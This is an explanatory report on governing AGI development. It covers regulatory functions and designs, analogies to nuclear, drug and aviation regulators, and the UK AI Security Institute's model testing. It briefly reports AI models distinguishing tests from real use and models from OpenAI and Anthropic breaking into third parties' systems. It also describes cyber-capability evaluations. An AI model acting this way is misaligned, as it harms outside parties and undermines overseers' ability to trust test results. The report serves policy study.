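# The institutions and laws needed to govern AGI development, and how policymakers can be engaged on them

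## What a government must be able to do to govern AGI development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Several companies are openly trying to build it. Governing AGI development means setting rules for how these companies train, test, use and release their systems, and having public bodies that can tell whether the companies follow them. As of early December 2026, the United States relies on a voluntary accord, though several states have laws and Congress has competing bills before it. The European Union has enforcement powers.

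Laws in this field mostly regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that train them, called frontier developers. Lawmakers usually identify these models by training compute (the amount of computation used in training), by cost or by the developer's revenue. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model by its potential danger, as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have capabilities posing severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the paper proposes come before anyone knows what the model can do. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a statute.

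Institutional capacity is a public body's ability to do its task, and passing a law does not create it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU, and treats a rule's legal force separately from the means of carrying it out. A statute can create a duty that depends on rules nobody has written yet. Voluntary guidance may carry no penalty even when it explains good practice in more detail than any statute.

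### Why frontier development is hard to oversee

Very few companies can develop a state-of-the-art AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments requested after a 2023 summit, puts the cost of one at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Having so few developers makes supervision easier in one way, because the regulator knows which companies to supervise. But hardly anybody outside those companies can afford to repeat the work and check it. The developers know what data went into training, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security, so officials depend on the companies for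 the facts they need to regulate them.

Developers' knowledge of their models is also incomplete. They cannot give numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, though makers of other safety-critical products often must give assurances of this kind. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

A government must also keep up with AI development, even though the best systems improve from month to month and a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. For example, some rules single out models by training compute. Developers have since learned to raise performance by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a threshold on training compute doesn't capture that improvement.

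Most product regulation starts when a product reaches the market, which may be too late for frontier AI. Thieves can copy a model before its release, and developers use new models internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use can differ from public use: staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to read the company's private code or launch training runs. An AI regulator may not even know that such a system exists, whereas nuclear inspectors in the United States work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing.

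### Three building blocks and six functions

*Frontier AI Regulation* was the first full statement of what a government would need. Written by people from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it proposed three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards and revising them as the science improves. The second is visibility for regulators, through registration, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to secure compliance, ranging from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can inspect sites and impose fines, to licensing. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation alone to fall short, but they also thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified.

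Earlier work briefly noted that companies use models internally before release, and gave this as a reason to consider licensing development as well as deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and sketched a first framework for it. Kwon and Casper then examined the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, and found gaps in all four. The two state laws cover internal use, but they do not define the trigger word "extensively", and companies file summaries quarterly, although their systems may change continuously. Under the federal bill, enforcement begins only when a company releases a system externally. Regulators also need information to know where to look, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it, and better drafting would not fully remove this circularity. The comparison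 dates from January 2026 and covers legal texts, so it does not show how officials would apply them.

None of the 2023 building blocks deals with emergencies, which have since become harder to ignore. With that added, a government needs to be able to do six things:

- Obtain information. California and New York require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note.
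- Evaluate models. AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute), found vulnerabilities that OpenAI lists in its documentation for GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.
- Set standards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies measures by which developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.
- Verify compliance. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.
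- Stop a dangerous activity. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.
- Respond to an emergency. The British government is looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, though a critic at the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the plan contains no new power and no timetable.

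The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to the end of August to assess 24 countries. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The writing group came largely from Chinese research institutions and left out military AI. The report warns against reading its results as a ranking. Counting published arrangements also probably overstates what governments can do, since an office counts whether or not anyone in it can test a model.

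### The resources behind the functions

Each function draws on some mix of six resources. Authority is the legal power to demand, inspect, fine or forbid. Staff means people who can test a frontier model and argue technical points with the engineers who built it. Money pays for these people and the computing power they use. Access covers the models, including those used internally, and the records about them. Independence is freedom from the companies and the politicians in office. Speed is the ability to act before the facts change.

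Having one or two of these does not get a public body very far. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the AI testing centre in the US Department of Commerce and began as the US AI Safety Institute. Transformer credits it with some of the best technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. AISI is richer. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, gives it about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, against $10 million for its American counterpart. (Transformer puts the funding gap at almost sixfold, which is smaller than Mint's figures imply.)

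AISI has no right of access to models. In September 2026 Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reported that Anthropic had not submitted Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, a first for a major model. ITPro has since reported that AISI again has early access to major US models. But a developer could still withhold another model, presumably when the stakes are highest.

Understaffing also makes a regulator less independent. A regulator that understands much less than the industry relies on the industry's account and may end up serving the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues suggest protections such as waiting periods before officials can take jobs with companies they regulated. Even governments with real authority struggle to act quickly enough. Satariano and Kang reported in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being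 left behind* (September 2026) that the EU's AI Act faced enforcement delays and already needed updating.

### Four designs

Governments can combine these powers in different ways, and most proposals are versions of four designs.

Under disclosure, the developer publishes a safety framework and reports specified failures to the state. The framework is its written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Disclosure costs the government little, but officials see only what the company chose to measure. Kwon and Casper found that neither the California law nor the New York law, as they then stood, provided for an independent check on those reports.

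Independent verification adds a private body, recognised by government, that checks the developer's models or practices. The idea draws partly on the theory of regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete under state supervision. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a version modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American broker-dealers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because nearly a century of securities law supports it and a government agency oversees it.

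Under a licensing scheme, a developer may not release a model, or in stricter versions train one, until a regulator approves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows from nuclear institutions and proposes making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining such a scheme. Developers would have to notify the government before a frontier training run and share the results of safety tests.

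Prohibition makes an activity illegal no matter how carefully a company does it. The EU's AI Act has banned specified AI practices since February 2025, and a similar ban for frontier AI might cover releasing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training systems beyond some level of capability. The state doesn't need staff to judge applications, but it must still detect violations.

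### The evidence dilemma

A government has to choose among these designs before it has conclusive evidence, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

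More testing before release does not solve the problem, because test results often fail to predict how models behave in use. In one study that the review describes, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable versions. An official who saw only the benchmark results would not have noticed the increase in errors.

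The review makes no policy recommendations, but it notes that several jurisdictions have turned to measures that mainly produce evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and that their usefulness in practice remains uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, also asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers. Reporting is sensible, but it helps most with harms that are frequent and survivable, where each case informs the response to the next. It helps much less where the first clear evidence would be the disaster itself, which is the case for which people propose licences and bans.

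### The case against a new regulator

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would not build much of this machinery. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that people will remain in control of how organisations use it. They consider catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results) the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They say that rules set in advance suit AI poorly because nobody can establish the risks before deployment. Letting victims sue works better, in their view, though it may be hard to prove in court what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage development.

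They favour resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm when it comes. Against biological weapons, that means screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works whether or not the attacker used AI. They also prefer several regulators to one in charge of everything.

Their objection to licensing is partly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, malicious actors can ignore a licence, and a defence that depends on a few gatekeepers fails all at once when one of them does. They also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add the example of encryption. The US government once restricted encryption software and criminally investigated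 a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Others worry about who benefits from new rules. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warning that AI companies lobbying for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging", an attempt to raise barriers against smaller rivals.

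The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor attack aggressive safety laws, such as the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, not laws against present harms. They themselves want more technical expertise in government, transparency from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which make up a fair part of the institutional capacity their opponents want. They also concede that resilience requires a lot from the state, because Congress must fund it and many agencies must cooperate, which the US federal government is not good at.

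People who expect rapid progress have several replies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the premise that AI is merely a new tool, though its author thinks some of the policy conclusions may be right anyway. A stronger reply is that harm can start inside the company training a system, and screening DNA orders does nothing about a system that slips out of control there. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less grant this, saying that some of their own measures, including the open release of models, could make it harder to control a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work.

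They also argued that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail in low-stakes settings, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more. Events in 2026 weakened that argument somewhat. OpenAI admitted that its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four versions of Anthropic's Claude broke into third parties' systems. These can still be seen as engineering failures of the kind that companies find and fix, but outsiders were harmed in the process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is starting to happen. He has inside knowledge, but also a company to promote. If he is right, companies will have less time to correct one failure before the next.

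Ramzanali and Lenhart think the United States has made do with existing law for decades and is worse off for it. They cite the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic, which applied a law to a purpose Congress never intended, with less transparency and stability than a dedicated statute would give. They want a new expert agency with a wide remit that includes competition and data protection. They argue persuasively that improvising does harm, but they don't show that Congress could create such an agency in time.

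### Where outsiders can influence policy

A policy passes through roughly five stages, and people outside government can affect each one. In the first, agenda setting, lawmakers decide which problems deserve attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, and a Mint columnist thought the warning had shaken public confidence.

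Interested parties often supply the text of bills. For example, Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have displaced (preempted) state rules on disclosure and incident reporting and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. After the draft leaked and critics objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong AI rules, explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a US bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate plus 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. So advocates also try to attach provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

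The next step is rulemaking, in which an agency turns the statute into detailed requirements and usually asks for public comment. Rules can define terms that the statute left undefined, such as "extensively" in the California and New York laws, and companies' lawyers will argue for the definitions they prefer.

Implementation consists of hiring, funding and enforcing. Outsiders take part mostly by joining as staff, and many of AISI's technical staff took a pay cut to leave AI companies and other employers. Politicians can undo this work without passing legislation. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI four days after he started.

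## How regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and medicines are built

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from agencies that already regulate dangerous technologies, most often three American ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. All three can keep a product off the market, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do. They have also had trouble staying independent, either of the companies they oversee or of the White House.

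### What the NRC has to work with

The NRC's budget for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 was $971.5 million, which funded 2,802 full-time posts, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. That budget is almost a hundred times CAISI's. Fees from the companies the NRC regulates covered $818.9 million, or about 84%. For the following year, the agency asked Congress for $892.3 million and 2,606 posts.

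Applicants pay the NRC by the hour for reviews, and plant owners also pay an annual fee. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) gives a proposed rate of $336 an hour, up about 5.7%. The NRC attributed most of the increase to having fewer staff working directly on its mission.

The number of budgeted posts is also a poor guide to who still works there. The NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that many of those who left were the most experienced people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, FedScoop reported in *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

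Pay is part of the problem. The NRC says it recruits well at entry level and trains people at length, but struggles to keep them once industry will pay the most for them. In 2024 Congress let the agency hire directly, pay more flexibly and give bonuses. GAO found that two years later the agency had given 18 people bonuses totalling $335,000 but had not used the other two powers. NRC officials blamed a reorganisation and an unfinished staffing review. An AI agency would have to compete for staff with richer companies than those in the nuclear industry, and would need to use any special hiring powers it had.

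### How a reactor gets its licence

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without the NRC's approval. The traditional route has two stages, a construction permit and an operating licence. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, written in 2020, describes it roughly as follows:

1. The company submits a safety analysis report, with the design, data about the site and an account of how the plant would cope with hypothetical accidents. It also assesses the environmental impact.
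2. NRC staff check that the application contains enough information to review, and hold a public meeting near the site.
3. Staff compare the plans with the regulations. They look at earthquakes, the surrounding population, emergency plans and whether the company is technically qualified to run a reactor, and they summarise their findings in a safety evaluation report.
4. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert group, makes its own review and writes to the commissioners.
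5. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a public hearing. Members of the public can petition to take part as full parties. If the application survives all this, the NRC issues the construction permit.
6. Before the plant can run, the company submits a final report on the finished design and its operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again.

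Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The licence lists the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass, along with the acceptance criteria, and the NRC verifies the results before it allows operation. This is probably the closest nuclear model for licensing a training run, since the regulator approves a plant before it exists and sets the criteria it must later meet.

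The NRC's licensing process is changing quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, with deadlines for the agency's decisions. In March 2026 the agency added a licensing route open to any type of reactor, so newer designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for conventional water-cooled reactors. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), contested licensing cases that open on or after 3 December 2026 follow one of three tracks, and even the most complex usually run on an 18-month schedule.

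### Inspectors who work at the plant

A licence would mean little if nobody checked how the company ran the plant afterwards, so the NRC stations its own staff there. Its predecessor tried this in 1974, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 sped up the expansion. By 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

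Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and in 2022 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 150 in all. They visit the control room, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Plant employees can bring safety concerns to them. When something goes wrong, the inspectors give the agency its first assessment.

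Federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, entitle Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and complied with security and radiation controls. The same rules, in an archived NRC copy, also require the plant's operator to give inspectors a rent-free office on site where nobody can see or overhear them.

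Inspectors who spend years at one plant may start to sympathise with it. To keep them objective, the NRC limits a posting to seven years, discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees, makes them disclose earlier relationships with staff or contractors, and has them inspect other sites. But inspectors who move on take their knowledge of the plant with them. In 1997 the NRC was already weighing objectivity against continuity. By then its resident inspectors had become less experienced, and more of them were leaving each year.

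In March 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner inspection programme but kept two resident inspectors at every plant. The changes, together with savings made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies this by citing 25 years of improving performance, and areas where inspectors spent a lot of time and found very little. But few findings could mean either that a plant no longer needs the inspections or that it performs well because inspectors keep coming. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), one NRC employee says that inspectors had found significant safety problems that plant operators had missed.

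By 2028, plant owners will also take over the NRC's security drills, in which mock attackers test a plant's guards, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that before the Fukushima meltdown in Japan, self-inspections overlooked safety problems during years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator.

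The NRC is well protected from politics on paper, but fixed terms and a separate budget evidently don't guarantee its independence when a president is determined to change the agency. The president nominates and the Senate confirms up to five commissioners for five-year terms. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has published a letter to the NRC's chairman that cites 27 rulemakings under the president's order and raises the question of whether anyone has assessed their combined effect on safety.

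### Medicines: the company must prove its case

A drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the FDA that the medicine is safe and works. Congress created this rule in two steps, each in response to a disaster. In 1937 a toxic liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

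The FDA begins regulating a drug long before it is sold. A company must submit laboratory and animal data before it gives the drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to block the trial. Testing usually starts with a small group and ends with large trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA reviewers then examine the data, often including results for individual patients. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Under most AI law, by contrast, a developer can release a model unless an official finds grounds to stop it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argues for moving AI regulation towards the FDA's approach, with the burden of proof on developers.

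By the late 1980s the FDA had too few people to review drug applications, and both drug companies and AIDS activists were angry about the delays. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay a fee with each application, and the FDA promised to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. The GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fee for an application with clinical data now exceeds $4 million, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

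A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy approval. The bigger worry is the review deadlines, which the FDA renegotiates with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal. FDA staff disputed the data. The GAO had earlier found that safety withdrawals rose after 1992, but the size of the rise depended on which years it compared.

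Faster approval also helps patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the Act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to people sooner, and that at most 56,000 were lost through drugs that later proved unsafe. Together, these studies suggest that reviewers sometimes rushed, not that companies bought approvals. An AI regulator could in principle charge fees without promising deadlines, but the drug companies agreed to pay because they got deadlines in return.

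### Aircraft: the company's employees act for the regulator

The FAA has never employed enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it delegates some of the work to manufacturers. A manufacturer can receive an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets some of its employees approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. The company pays these employees, and the FAA chooses which decisions to keep for itself. At the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, about 1,500 people at Boeing worked under this arrangement, and the FAA office that oversaw them had around 45 people.

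Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Several official inquiries then looked at how the aircraft had passed certification.

In October 2019, an international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the regulator.

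The House transportation committee found in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, a delay he judged would have been catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

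In January 2020, a special committee advising the US transportation secretary called the delegation system effective and recommended keeping it. This is compatible with the other findings, because delegation can work if the regulator has enough expertise to notice which parts of a design are new and dangerous. The FAA lacked the expertise to catch the danger in MCAS. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated certification work at large manufacturers, and banned companies from interfering with them.

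After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA's head admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing sign off on some finished jets itself again. An AI regulator with a few dozen engineers would face the same pressure to delegate and would be even less likely to know what it had missed.

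### Did regulation stop nuclear power?

Opponents of AI licensing often point to the regulation of nuclear reactors. They argue that a regulator gets blamed for an accident but not for a plant that nobody builds, so it keeps adding requirements until building becomes unaffordable. Utilities then burn coal, and the air pollution kills far more people than nuclear power has. Trump complained in his executive order that the NRC "has failed to license new reactors" despite better technology. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* counts only two reactors that became operational in nearly 40 years under the process the agency introduced in 1989.

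The two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are weak evidence against licensing. The NRC licensed them in about four years, but building them took more than a decade and cost over $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. The agency also licensed reactors that utilities never finished, including two in South Carolina that their owners abandoned in 2017 after the supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt.

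In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase.

The regulator is still partly responsible. Rules can also raise the cost of labour and supervision, and a company that expects delays may never apply. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) finds that many of the slowest steps result from procedures the NRC controls, such as the format of hearings and the order of internal reviews. The agency could have sped these up without accepting a less safe reactor. The nuclear record is therefore a good argument against slow and unpredictable procedures, but a weaker one against requiring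 approval.

### Where the analogies break down

A licensing agency needs something to measure. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's core would suffer damage, and the NRC's benchmark is about once in 10,000 years of operation. A failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Drug reviewers use randomised trials. Bengio and colleagues noted that frontier AI developers have no comparable figure. An official with full legal power to refuse a model would therefore still have no agreed standard for deciding whether to do so.

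Developers also release new models several times a year, so a review on the NRC's 18-month schedule would end after the model was obsolete. A model changes whenever its developer retrains it or connects it to new tools, whereas an approved drug keeps the same molecule. The FDA approves a drug for a named condition, so it can weigh the benefits against the risks for patients with that condition. That's hard to do for a system people use for almost anything.

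Regulators didn't always have settled methods when they started. The US government licensed commercial reactors from the late 1950s, but the first full study of accident probabilities appeared only in 1975. Early regulators used strong containment buildings and distance from cities to make up for what they couldn't calculate. The 1962 drug law required "adequate and well-controlled" studies when many companies' trials were poor, which helped make the randomised trial standard. An AI regulator might push the science forward in the same way, and rely on isolation and restricted access in the meantime. The older agencies also learned from accidents, but AI accidents may often be too damaging for a regulator to learn this way safely.

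Resident inspection seems to transfer best to AI, because an inspector can read records and talk to staff even when no decisive test exists. The proposals in Congress for embedded evaluators, outside or government assessors based at a developer, follow much the same idea. But a reactor inspector checks what the company does against a detailed licence, while an evaluator at an AI company would mostly have the company's own safety framework to go by.

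Evaluators would also be harder to find. Some of the NRC's resident inspectors learned about reactors in the US Navy, and the NRC then gave them further training and a qualification exam. In frontier AI, most people with comparable experience got it at the companies they would have to inspect.

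## The UK AI Security Institute: technical skill without legal power

Britain has built a large team that can test frontier AI models but hasn't given it any legal power over the companies that make them. Congress did the reverse with America's nuclear and drug regulators, giving them the power to refuse a product before anyone had settled methods for judging one.

### From one researcher to more than a hundred

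In June 2023 the British government's technology department had one AI researcher, according to Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just arrived to lead a new taskforce on frontier AI. According to a timeline from the AI Security Institute, which Hogarth now chairs, the taskforce recruited advisers from AI research and national security within 11 weeks and tripled the capacity of its research team by the end of October.

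The taskforce became AISI in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could not regulate AI effectively until they understood it better. By February 2024 AISI was testing models before their release, and by May it had more than 30 technical staff. *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), by Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, says it had tested more than 30 models. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies.

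The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The computing helps it do research and test models that anyone can download. But a closed model such as Claude normally runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, so AISI cannot test it without the developer's consent, however much hardware the government buys.

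### Hiring outside the usual rules

British law normally requires the civil service to recruit on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can allow exceptions for a limited time. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit.

In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) took its recruitment difficulties to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who had firm expectations about how an employer would recruit them. AISI can now hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Other recruits must still meet the civil service's nationality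 requirements, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.

AISI also has some freedom over pay. One of its advertisements placed a research post outside the government's pay framework for digital specialists because the job needed deep expertise in frontier AI. Policy staff earn more ordinary salaries. AISI's *Strategy Lead* advertisement offered £54,415 plus a pension contribution of £15,764. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI has recruited very well, even though many technical staff accept pay cuts.

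Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also worked in the industry. Hiring such people is probably the only quick way to get the skills. It also carries a risk that inspectors will come to see things as the company does, like the risk the NRC tries to limit with its seven-year postings.

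### One evaluation, step by step

AISI cannot demand access to a model, so an evaluation starts with an agreement. The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, and AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. After its first year, AISI said it had concentrated on testing models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Developers can also switch off some of a model's safety filters so that testers can find out the most it could do if misused.

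Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too powerful for general release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's cyber capabilities in two parts, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The first part used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI averaged this over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of how much computing a run uses.)

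Each of those challenges tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. So for the second part, AISI used a cyber range, a simulated company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

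Mythos Preview failed on another range, built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended target. These conclusions were soon out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which took over the first network in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial range in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

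### Who sees the results

AISI discusses its findings with the developer, national security officials and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It shares less with the public. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, AISI had evaluated 22 models, which it did not name, and published only two detailed evaluations. It has published more since, including its evaluation of Mythos Preview. Some secrecy makes sense, because a full account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company released a model despite a worrying result.

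Developers are free to ignore the findings, but they often act on them. Beaumont reports that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that AISI helped developers fix weaknesses in their safeguards. Companies have good reasons to want this help, since the testing is expert and they might otherwise learn of a weakness from an attacker. But AISI has no remedy if a company disagrees about how serious a weakness is or wants to release the model before fixing it.

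On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the institute's hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against misuse. That may well be an adequate answer, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own judgment that it was.

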